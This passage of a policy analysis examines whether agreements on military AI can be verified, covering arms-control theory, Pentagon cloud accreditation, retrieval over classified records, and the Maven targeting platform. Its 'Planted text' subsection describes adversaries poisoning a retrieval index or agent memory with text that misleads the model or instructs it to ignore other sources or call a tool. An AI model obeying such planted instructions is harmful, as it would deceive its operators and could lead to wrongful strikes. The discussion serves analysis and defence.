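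Part of this reasoning depends on the assumption that a general model needs fine-tuning on military data before it is useful in battle. Retrieval weakens that assumption. A military customer who relies on retrieval does no new training that anyone could report, which strengthens the paper's case against computing thresholds. An armed force can also supply its own files on people when it runs the model, so the case for removing personal data from training is weaker.

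Separation would also make fingerprints useful again. If an agreement barred commercial models from military systems, an inspector could establish a violation by finding a commercial model's known fingerprint on a military network, without reading any prompts. The rule would be crude, because it would ban a military relief assistant along with the strike planner. An armed force could also defeat the fingerprint comparison by slightly fine-tuning its copy of the model.

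Rules for whole systems could allow the relief assistant, but the parties would have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces the risk limits for today's defense systems to Cold War analyses of nuclear technology, and points out that governments have yet to agree on comparable limits for AI. Inspectors would also need to see the tools, data and permissions around the model. Either kind of rule would require outsiders to inspect a military network.

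## The case that neither can be inspected in military hands

Skeptics doubt that an armed force would let a rival onto a classified network, even just to look for a copy of a model, let alone to examine a deployed system. They would base agreements on things outsiders can observe without that access, such as what armed forces do, how much computing power a country has, and what suppliers sell.

### What an inspection gives away

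Arms races are expensive, and rivals could often do better by agreeing to limit their weapons, yet they rarely agree. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this mainly to the difficulty of monitoring. A state has to reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but not so much that it endangers itself. Let $d$ be the least access that would expose a violation, and $s$ the most that a state can grant before the risk outweighs the benefit of the agreement. The two sides can find an acceptable form of inspection only if

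$$d \le s$$

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives an example from Iraq. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared they would learn how his security forces worked and that foreign powers would use this knowledge to attack his regime.

The risk is at least as great for the strike-planning assistant. A rival who read the target lists and intelligence reports in its prompts could move the targets and hunt for the sources. Even a state that was keeping an agreement not to use AI for strike planning would have to prove it by showing its logistics assistant's prompts, which would reveal how much fuel and ammunition it had, and where.

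### Why some technologies are easier to inspect

The values of $d$ and $s$ depend partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) explains this with two properties of technologies with both military and civilian uses.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. A battleship has heavy guns and armor that a cargo ship lacks, whereas uranium plants for power stations and for bombs can be identical. Distinguishability also depends on whether the two versions share a development process, whether their owners deploy them in similar ways, and how quickly one can become the other. Low distinguishability raises $d$ because inspectors have to look more closely.

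Integration is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. Inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's aircraft or tanks. Inspectors at a drone factory may discover weak points in many other drones, along with trade secrets. High integration therefore lowers $s$. The two properties together give four cases:

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
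| **Few uses** | Long-range rockets since 1970: US-Soviet limits | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships: limits that states checked with their own intelligence | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970: no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Space technology moved into it during the Cold War. In the 1960s US intelligence agencies could tell Soviet scientific satellites from orbiting weapons, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and satellites supported much of the ordinary work of both countries' armed forces. Soviet negotiators wanted the US Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could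 verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections could disclose too much about US forces. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 weapon technologies. Five were in the dead zone in recent decades, and only one of those, biological weapons, has a treaty, which has no means of verification. This is some evidence for the theory, but five cases are few, and the data include no attempt at an agreement for one of them, motor vehicles. Technology is also only one influence on arms control. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty after a change of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible.

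The data set also leaves out technologies that support weapons, such as electricity and communications. A language model resembles these more than it resembles a missile, so placing it in the scheme is an extrapolation. Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless predict that AI will fall in the dead zone. They expect military AI to look like civilian AI, and any sign of its purpose to be hidden in code that states will refuse to disclose.

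A relief assistant and a strike-planning assistant can run on the same unmodified commercial model and differ only in their scaffold and data. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, so an armed force can use the same model for payroll and for targeting. Inspecting the scaffold and data would reveal the model's purpose, but these are what an armed force most needs to hide.

However, Vaynman and Volpe hold the methods of monitoring constant. If inspectors could learn from a check only whether a state had broken a rule, the state could safely allow even a very thorough one.

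### Why data centers are easier to check than weapons

Harack and colleagues think that cryptography could provide something close to such a check for data centers. To keep their conclusions from depending on favorable conditions, they make four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to train a large model across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency, so rules must cover small sites too.
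- Algorithms may improve fast, so the same chips may soon produce far more capable models.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may need detailed rules even for that work, so any check must protect secrets.

They then rate six kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them:

| Agreement | If implemented in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
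|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Pool resources toward a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data-center computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Rules on data centers are at first the less verifiable of the last two but later become much easier to verify than the other. The main reason is that inspectors can examine a data center's building and hardware without seeing what the chips compute. Equipment inside would log hashes of the data. Software at a neutral data center would later check the data against the hashes and the rules, and release only the result. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash program could cover a few key sites in about a year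 and that wider coverage would take one to three years. They acknowledge that no such system existed and that it was not yet clear whether anyone could make the neutral site secure enough.

Weapons are harder to inspect because almost any detail of their design could help an enemy defeat them, so states are unlikely to tolerate physical inspection. The owner can also load new software once the inspectors have left. A state would need special hardware to prove which model a weapon contains, and nobody was known to have built such hardware by 2025. To prove, without showing foreign inspectors the records, that its troops had used the weapon lawfully, it would need a way to turn the laws of war into tests that a computer can run.

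The study's chapter on deployment gives reasons to doubt that inspectors could check the strike-planning assistant by about 2030, the date the table might suggest because the assistant may run in a data center. People use models in many places and for many purposes, and records of use are more sensitive than records of training. A small amount of use can cause serious harm, so inspectors might have to examine a large share of it. Most methods for proving that a particular model produced an output were also many times slower than producing the output. Cankaya's later work on exact re-runs eases that last problem but not the others.

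Even complete records might not show whether a use was allowed. Harack and colleagues give the example of a search for software flaws, which an attacker and a defender could request in identical words. A military could deliberately create the same difficulty by using a scaffold that replaced "target" with "delivery point" before the text reached the data center.

Tools are a further obstacle. Harack and colleagues write that their scheme is not sufficient on its own for a model that uses outside tools such as the internet, because data can enter and leave through the tools, and that this may be impossible to fix. The strike-planning assistant's agent loop depends on outside tools. Inspectors could also monitor the weapons-planning software and the target database, but they would have to put monitoring equipment throughout a targeting network. The scheme also covers only computers that inspectors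 know about, and an armed force could run an open-weight model on other computers.

The "Yes" for data centers is therefore most convincing for simple rules, such as a ban on running unapproved models, and much less convincing for a rule against planning strikes.

### What an agreement could govern instead

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states try to manage behavior where they cannot verify limits on a technology. Other states would then watch for the effects of an action, whatever technology was used. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is a precedent because it restricted only the battlefield use of chemical and biological weapons, the activity that other states could observe most easily. The drawback is that states can respond to a violation only after it has caused damage.

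Harack and colleagues report that international talks on autonomous weapons have similarly shifted from technical definitions to whether a weapon stays within a responsible chain of human command. In practice, each government mostly checks its own forces against its own reading of the rules, and others see very little of the process.

A related position is that existing law on the use of force should bind armed forces whatever software they use. The laws of war require commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions, no matter who or what drew up the target list. Government experts at the UN affirmed in 2019 that these laws apply fully to autonomous weapons. They also applied to the school strike in Minab, and people could ask whether the strike was lawful without first establishing what Claude did.

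Outsiders could see the strike, but its legality depends partly on what US officers knew and checked beforehand. The records of this are secret, and the Pentagon has still not published its review. Secrecy can therefore also obstruct an investigation into whether a rule of conduct was broken. Cyber operations are even harder to investigate, because victims often cannot tell who attacked them.

Limits on computing sites would let states act before any damage occurs. Harack and colleagues favor agreements about the sources of power over agreements about power itself, much as an agreement might cover coal and steel rather than tanks. Chips are physical and finite, so the more of them inspectors account for, the fewer remain for secret work. But a planning staff needs few chips, so a limit on data centers would restrain a country's total use of AI without preventing any particular use.

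Supply rules would apply to companies that sell chips, models or access to them. Harack and colleagues note that a buyer can seldom prove that it will not misuse what it receives, so sellers would have to rely on trust or refuse the sale. Refusing would not affect an armed force that had already downloaded an open-weight model.

### Whether unverified rules would hold

An agreement is unlikely to change what states do if nobody can detect violations, as Harack and colleagues argue from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. When the same two sides play repeatedly, the fear of losing future cooperation can deter them from cheating.

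Suppose that a violation brings a one-time gain $g$. With probability $q$ it also leads the other side to abandon the agreement, which costs the violator $\ell$ in every later year. If each year counts for a fraction $\delta$ as much as the year before, complying pays when

$$g \le q\,\ell\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

If the gain is twice the yearly loss and $\delta$ is 0.9, $q$ must be at least 22%. So even quite unreliable detection can deter cheating, provided the other side responds.

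The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, argues that US governments are reluctant to act on violations because they want to protect the negotiating process, and that they keep to agreements long after their opponents have stopped. In the example above, if the United States detected half of all violations and acted on a quarter of those, $q$ would be 12.5% and a state would gain by cheating. The criticism applies equally to treaties with inspections, so it is not a reason to prefer such treaties to rules of conduct.

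States have sometimes accepted rules they could not verify. They agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention without verification, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. They concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention only after decades of work on verification. Harack and colleagues expect states to demand more verification for AI because the military stakes may be high.

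The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 also had no inspections, but each side's intelligence services could watch the other's shipyards. Rules of conduct, too, are more likely to hold when violations are visible, as they would be under a ban on attacking certain kinds of sites. A requirement that a person approve every target would be less likely to hold, because nobody outside the command post could tell whether it was met.

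### Questions that divide the three views

Some people would inspect the model, some would regulate the deployed system, and some expect both to fail in military hands. Part of their disagreement is about facts, and it comes down to five questions:

1. Are unmodified commercial models good enough for military work? If they are, an inspector will find no trace of that work in the weights.
2. Do some military tasks require retraining? If they do, weight inspection would have something to find.
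3. Does the base model set the limit on what the whole system can do? A cap on models would restrain armed forces only if better scaffolds cannot make up for a weaker model.
4. Who can see how an armed force uses a model? A developer or cloud host might notice forbidden uses, but possibly not on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside.
5. Can negotiators define a deployed system precisely enough to write rules for it, and can inspectors check it without learning military secrets? If not, the remaining options are rules on conduct, computing sites and supply, along with whatever limits on models the parties can verify.

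## How a commercial model is connected to classified data

To use a commercial model on secret work, an armed force has to run it on a network approved to hold secret data and supply the relevant records, because the model's weights do not contain them. The force can do both without retraining the model. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where cloud companies advertise their security approvals to win government customers.

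### Security levels and what accreditation checks

The Pentagon sorts cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The Defense Information Systems Agency sets the rules, and its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines four "Impact Levels", numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6. Two other labels are used for data that is more secret.

| Label | Data |
|---|---|
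| Impact Level 2 | Public information and other unclassified data of low sensitivity |
| Impact Level 4 | Unclassified information that the law or government policy requires agencies to protect |
| Impact Level 5 | Unclassified information that needs more protection, including data from national security systems |
| Impact Level 6 | Classified information up to Secret |
| "Impact Level 7" | The most highly classified systems |
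| Top Secret | Information above Secret, under separate rules |

The guide covers nothing above Secret. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes "Impact Level 7" as only a semi-official term. A newer edition, released in December 2025, still has four levels, according to Knox Systems' *What Is DoD Impact Level 4?* (2026), a vendor's explainer.

Accreditation is the official approval that lets a service handle data at a given level. For Level 4 and above, some part of the Pentagon must first sponsor the service. An accredited outside firm usually tests it against a long list of security requirements, and DISA reviews the results. If DISA finds them acceptable, it issues a provisional authorization, which covers only that service and not everything the company sells. Each military organization that wants to use the service then needs its own authorizing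 official to accept the risk of putting its data there.

These checks mainly concern the hosting environment. DISA assesses whether a service is "secure enough to host DOD information", so its requirements cover tasks such as vetting the provider's staff, separating customers' data and responding to intrusions. They do not measure how well a language model plans or what harm it could do. A military office may run such tests itself, but approval at Level 6 is not evidence that a model passed them.

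Accreditation does not require new weights. At Level 6, the provider must use dedicated infrastructure, separate from what serves its other customers, but DISA expects it to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial infrastructure.

### Commercial models on US military networks

GPT-4 was in Microsoft's Top Secret government cloud by May 2024, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations*. The formal approvals came later, in September 2024 for Levels 4 and 5 and in early 2025 for Level 6 and Top Secret, according to Phillips (2025) in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*.

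Claude reached Secret data through software from Palantir, a data-analysis company. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that US defense and intelligence agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models within Palantir's AI platform. Palantir already had an environment with Level 6 accreditation on Amazon's cloud, and Claude ran inside it. Claude later became part of Palantir's tools for Maven, the targeting platform.

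In May 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, obtained approval at Levels 4 and 5 for models in GovCloud, its service for government customers. *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (AWS, 2025) lists the models by version: Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1, Claude 3 Haiku, and two sizes of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model. The approval also covered Amazon's software for building agents and for connecting a model to a customer's own documents, so military customers could rent approved parts of a scaffold along with the model. According to AWS, GovCloud has since added OpenAI's GPT models and Claude Opus 4.8.

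When AWS publicized the approval in June, its *Accelerating government innovation* quoted Meta's Molly Montgomery as saying that Llama could power applications in "secure or disconnected environments". An armed force can download an open-weight model and install it on its own closed network. No cloud company would then have an approval to announce, so outsiders might never hear of the installation.

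Google obtained Level 6 approval in May 2025 for a version of its cloud that customers can run on their own premises, including an appliance for air-gapped networks. Palmer (2025), a Google vice president, announced the approval, and Google Cloud later said the approval allows the Pentagon to use Gemini models with Secret data.

Most military users use these models through GenAI.mil, an unclassified portal. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, opened it on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini as the first model. According to the War Department's launch announcement (2025), all of the portal's tools are approved for Level 5. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok were added on August 31, 2026.

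The delay between a model's commercial release and its arrival on the portal varies. Gemini 3.1 Pro arrived in April 2026, eight weeks after commercial customers received it. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, says in Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) that Google accredits software faster because it separates government customers by software instead of building separate data centers. Google cannot do this for Secret data, because DISA requires dedicated infrastructure. The ChatGPT version took longer. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that work on it began in February 2026 and that an OpenAI official expected it in early July, almost two months before it appeared.

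The Pentagon describes this version, ChatGPT Mil, as "tailored to warfighter needs", but its announcement, *Department of War Launches OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil*, lists chat, files, projects and custom versions of the chatbot as features and does not mention retraining. Anthropic, by contrast, offers Claude Gov models that it built for national security customers.

Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported that the number of users grew quickly, to almost 1.7 million by early July. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reports more than 1.3 million users and "tens of millions" of prompts in the first five months. That is an average of fewer than 80 prompts per user, so many people probably used the portal only occasionally.

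Officials told Nextgov in April that users had built more than 100,000 agents on the portal with a Google tool that needs little coding experience. But in September an official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) said, "I can't build agents." The official also complained that the portal had no API, the channel through which other programs send requests to a model, and could not work inside an email inbox. Both accounts can be true if the portal's agents work only within the portal. The official claimed to do in 20 minutes at home, with a paid Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that missing connections to other software held the portal back more than model quality did.

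The largest expansion onto classified networks came on May 1, 2026, when the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Levels 6 and 7 and permit "lawful operational use". Some of the companies develop models, while others mainly supply computing infrastructure. Some had not finished negotiating their contracts, and the Pentagon did not tell reporters when the models would be available or how much it would pay. The announcement is therefore evidence that the Pentagon permitted this use, but it does not establish that the models were being used.

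By September, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Claude to other models after a contract dispute with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the official in charge of Pentagon research and engineering, told reporters that Maven had switched months earlier and that its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael was defending the government's side of the dispute, so his comparison deserves some caution. The speed of the change still suggests that the data and software around the model did not depend heavily on Claude.

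Allied governments run similar schemes. In Australia, registered assessors examine the security of cloud services. Palantir has announced that its Foundry data platform passed at the PROTECTED level, which is below Secret. As in the United States, the assessment covers the platform that holds a customer's data, not the abilities of any model connected to it.

### How retrieval works

A newly accredited model has only the information it learned in training, most of it from public text. Retrieval gives it information from outside that training, and the cloud companies sell retrieval software alongside the models. Microsoft's version, Azure AI Search, stores, indexes and searches an organization's own data, and Phillips lists it as available in the Secret and Top Secret clouds. In its launch announcement for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon also named retrieval as a feature of Gemini.

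Before anyone asks a question, software splits the organization's documents into short passages. A second neural network, usually much smaller than the commercial model, then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar lists. The software stores the embeddings in an index, along with each passage's text, date, source and classification.

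When a user asks a question, the same network converts the question into an embedding, and the software looks for the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. A common measure is cosine similarity. For a question $q$ and a passage $d$,

$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom adjusts for their lengths, so only their direction counts. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, and two that have nothing in common score 0. The software takes the $k$ passages with the highest scores and puts them in the prompt. Many systems also search for exact words, which helps with unit names and code words that rarely appear in public text.

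Similarity is a poor guide to questions about numbers and distances. An officer who asks which engineer units are within 20 kilometers of a bridge needs a table of units and positions, not passages that sound like the question. The scaffold can describe the table in the prompt, and the model can write a database query as a tool call:

```
SELECT unit, last_report
FROM positions
WHERE type = 'engineer' AND km_to_north_bridge < 20
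```

The database returns the matching rows, and the scaffold adds them to the prompt. A database query is more exact than similarity search, but a badly written one can still return the wrong units.

The software needs to check permissions before it adds anything to the prompt. It compares each record's classification with the user's account and leaves out whatever the user may not see. Telling the model to keep a record secret would be much weaker protection, because a model can repeat anything in its prompt.

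### An example with three records

Suppose an officer asks, "Can tanks cross North Bridge?" and the index holds three records. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three, which roughly represent bridges, heavy vehicles and supplies. The question's embedding is $(0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0)$.

| Record | Embedding | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' survey, 60 days old: North Bridge can carry tanks | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
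| Patrol report, last night: a supply truck turned back at North Bridge because the roadway had cracked | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 |
| Fuel schedule for a tank battalion | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0.17 |

All four embeddings have length 1, so the similarity is the top of the fraction. For the survey, it is $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0 = 0.96$.

If $k$ is 2, the scaffold sends the model the survey, the patrol report and the question. A competent model can compare the dates and warn that the bridge may no longer be safe for tanks. If $k$ is 1, the scaffold sends only the survey and the question, and the model will probably answer yes.

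If the staff deletes the index, the model receives just the question and can only guess or make general remarks about bridges.

Only the prompt has changed, so the weights have the same fingerprint before the staff connects the index, while it is in use and after it is deleted. An inspector given the weights at any of these times could not learn from them that North Bridge exists.

Deleting the index may not remove every copy of the records, because chat histories and notes that an agent saves for later tasks can also contain them. Grok for Government, for instance, offers persistent projects and reusable "playbooks" to store an organization's knowledge, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. These are all ordinary files outside the model, so a thorough deletion would have to include them, but it would not change the weights.

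### Retrieval compared with fine-tuning

The staff could instead fine-tune the model on its records, which would change the weights and their fingerprint. Fine-tuning has several disadvantages for facts that change daily.

Mishra and colleagues note that what a model learns in training stays fixed until someone trains it again. To teach the model what last night's patrol reported, the staff would have to retrain it, and it might still repeat the old claim that tanks can cross. With retrieval, a clerk can add the new report in seconds.

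Fine-tuning a model on classified records also makes secrecy harder to manage. If the records come from several classification levels, the model might reveal any of them to any user, because its weights contain no labels showing who may see which record. The force would need a separate model for each level of access, or would have to classify the whole model at the level of the most sensitive record used to train it. It would also have trouble removing a record from the model, for the same reason that developers cannot reliably remove personal information from a trained model.

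It is less certain how much retrieval would help an intelligence staff with its own reports. Ram and colleagues measured large gains, but they used public text and tested how well a model predicts the next word.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model an unusual format or a specialized skill. The Pentagon has not relied on retrieval alone. Under an agreement worth up to $200 million, Anthropic planned to develop prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data. A force can also combine the two methods by training a model to read its reports and retrieving the latest ones. Inspecting the weights might then reveal the training, but it would miss the retrieved reports.

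### How retrieval fails

**Stale records.** Similarity scores don't measure whether a record is still true. In the example, the outdated survey outranks last night's patrol report because its wording is closer to the question. The scaffold could favor recent records, for instance by halving a record's score for every 30 days of age. The survey's score would then fall to 0.24, and the patrol report would come first. But the same rule would also make old records that are still correct rank lower, such as the only survey of a remote bridge.

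If the database holds an outdated entry and nothing newer, as with the school in Minab, no ranking rule can correct the error. Retrieval could make the error more convincing by attaching a reference to it.

**Missed records.** The search can miss records when the user's wording is vague, as it often is, or when the answer requires two records that do not resemble each other. Suppose the patrol report had called the bridge "Crossing 4", and only an old map index recorded that Crossing 4 is North Bridge. A single search for "North Bridge" might find the map index but not the report.

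An agent can use what it has just learned to search again, in this case for "Crossing 4". Mishra and colleagues describe this use of repeated searches as a response to the weaknesses of a single search. They also warn that errors can build up from one search to the next. If a task needs three records and each search independently has a 90% chance of finding its record, the agent finds all three about 73% of the time.

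Retrieving more records for each query reduces the risk of missing a relevant one but adds irrelevant material. Mishra and colleagues cite research finding that models often overlook relevant text in the middle of a long prompt. Newer models may do better, but a longer prompt also gives the model more chances to use the wrong record.

Security rules can also cause misses. If the officer in the example has no permission to read patrol reports, the software will leave out last night's report and the model will receive only the survey, so its answer will be wrong even though the access control worked as intended. The scaffold could warn that it has withheld something, but the warning itself might reveal a secret.

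**Planted text.** An adversary who can get a document into the index can write it to match a question that officers are likely to ask. Suppose someone plants a message that reads, "Can tanks cross North Bridge? Yes, engineers repaired it today." Its embedding might be almost identical to the question's, giving a similarity close to 1. With $k$ at 2, the scaffold would send the model the planted message and the old survey, which both support the same wrong answer. It would no longer send the true report.

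Planted text can also contain instructions. The model receives its orders and the retrieved documents as one stream of text, so it may follow a planted instruction to ignore other sources or call a certain tool. Mishra and colleagues list poisoning an agent's memory among the main risks of these systems. Memory poisoning can be worse than a single bad document because the agent may save the false information and use it again in later tasks.

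A closed network makes it harder for outsiders to tamper with a database directly. But intelligence agencies collect material that adversaries have written, including intercepted messages, captured documents and social media posts, and some of it will be indexed as part of normal work. On unclassified systems, outside text can reach the model more directly. Gemini on GenAI.mil checks its answers against Google Search. The Pentagon presented this at launch as a way to make the answers reliable, but it also brings text from the open web into the prompt.

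Accreditation offers little protection against planted documents, because they can arrive through approved channels and sit in a properly secured database. Operators can restrict who can add records, track where each one came from and show users the original text beside the answer. These measures work only if someone reads the originals, and officers who urgently need an answer have little time to read them.

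## Planning and targeting platforms built on commercial models

Retrieval gives a model military records, but a staff that plans strikes also needs live sensor data, a way to compare weapons and a way to send orders. The Maven Smart System provides US forces with all of these in one program. It is the best-documented case of a commercial language model inside a targeting system, although most of the system is older than the model.

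### From detection to order

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to search drone video for possible targets automatically. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. Its software for the project is the Maven Smart System, usually shortened to Maven. The most detailed public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. It draws on public demonstrations, press reports, a book by Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents, so part of the account comes from the company that sells the product.

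A strike goes through five steps:

1. **Data collection.** Maven combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, connected 179 data sources to it in 2024 and has added more since.
2. **Detection.** Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts confirm or correct the labels.
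3. **Strike options.** The user selects a target. A recommendation algorithm then ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
4. **Order.** The user picks an option and orders the strike from the same screen.
5. **Assessment.** The user watches the result through drone and satellite feeds.

Staff previously had to move information by hand among eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said people once spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. Much of Maven's value therefore comes from putting that information in one place, which does not require a language model.

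### What the language model adds

Palantir connects Maven to language models through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS describes three of the platform's tools. Maven Threads answers questions about documents a user uploads. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organization's own information and tools. With Maven Logic, users can build functions that call a language model, without writing code. For example, a staff might build one that extracts the place, the time and any vehicles mentioned in each new patrol report.

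Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can also look for patterns across thousands of detections. The models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action, the military term for alternative plans. Palantir demonstrated a similar use in 2023, with an analyst asking an assistant about the battlefield and receiving proposed plans, but the demonstration illustrated features the company still intended to build.

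*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a larger role. After Claude was added to Maven in late 2024, commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and produce new lists from damage reports within minutes. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) concludes from the Iran campaign that AI is now "at the heart of American warfighting". Kevin Baker considers Claude's role marginal. Software can produce a ranked list with a language model or an ordinary database query, and no public record shows how often staffs relied on each.

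| Task | Older software | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images | Vision models mark them | Can look for patterns across many detections |
| Using written reports | Brings them into the platform | Summarizes them and answers questions |
| Choosing a weapon | Ranks the available options | Can draft courses of action |
| Ordering the strike | Transmits the user's choice | No role in public accounts |
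| Assessing damage | Displays sensor feeds | May read damage reports and suggest new targets |

Engineers often train or fine-tune vision models on specialized images, so an inspector could learn the purpose of a model that recognizes missile launchers from its training record. The training records of the first Claude models on Palantir's platform would probably reveal less about their military use, because those models were commercial products. It is unclear whether Maven later ran Claude Gov, the version for national security customers.

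### What the performance figures measure

In exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS quotes this comparison from an earlier assessment. The result cannot be due to Claude, which was added to Maven only in late 2024. The comparison is also between an exercise and a war, in which the enemy interferes and mistakes have consequences.

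An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson anonymously that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The public version of the claim includes no baseline or explanation of how the gains were measured, and the agency had itself produced Maven's vision models.

The claim also implies that language models took over most of the work that remained. Suppose they can do a share $f$ of it. Even if they did that share instantly, the whole process would become faster by a factor of at most

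$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

A fivefold gain therefore requires $f$ to be at least 80%. That is plausible if staff spent most of their remaining time reading and writing, but not if they spent much of it checking targets or waiting for approval.

During the first 24 hours of the Iran war, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. According to a White House count that Klare cites, they struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. These totals also depend on how many aircraft and munitions were available and how many targets planners had prepared before the war. They don't show how many of the targets were chosen correctly.

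Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, which is close to Palantir's statement that the number doubles every six months. The count includes everyone who uses the platform, which the Pentagon has been extending to all commands and the National Guard Bureau, so most users may never plan a strike or use the language-model tools.

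### Competing accounts of the Minab strike

Klare reports more than 170 deaths in the Minab school strike; O'Connor's later figure is 156. According to a preliminary Central Command assessment that Klare summarizes, the intelligence was outdated and the building had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and blamed human error in wartime.

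Both accounts could be correct, because software can copy an outdated record into a target list. The dispute is mainly about whether the software made people less likely to catch the mistake. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it. This bias could make the approval of targets a formality.

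The number of targets makes this a reasonable concern. If 20 people split the review of 1,000 targets over one 12-hour shift, they would have about 14 minutes for each target. That might be enough to look at a recent satellite image, but not to investigate a doubtful case. There may in fact have been more reviewers, and they may have approved many targets before the war.

"AI-generated" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to a vision model, the recommendation algorithm or Claude. To establish the cause, investigators would need to know which program put the building on the list, what the reviewer saw and how long the review took. They could not learn any of this by inspecting Claude's weights, but they might learn it from Maven's logs.

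### Agents that search without being asked

In Maven's published demonstrations, the language model responds only when a user asks a question. In June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, whose agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The announcement names two contractors, Palantir and the agent-coordination software company Lumbra, but does not identify the underlying models or give any test results.

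The Pentagon says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", but commanders would choose from a short list that software had drawn up. An agreement that required a human decision for every strike would permit this, even though the agents would influence which targets a commander considered.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports doubts about whether agents are ready for this work. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of SAP, argued in 2025 that a language model performs a limited amount of computation for each piece of text, so some tasks are too complex for it to do reliably. This argument is weaker against agents than against a single model answer, because a scaffold can call the model many times and pass difficult calculations to other software, such as Maven's recommendation algorithm.

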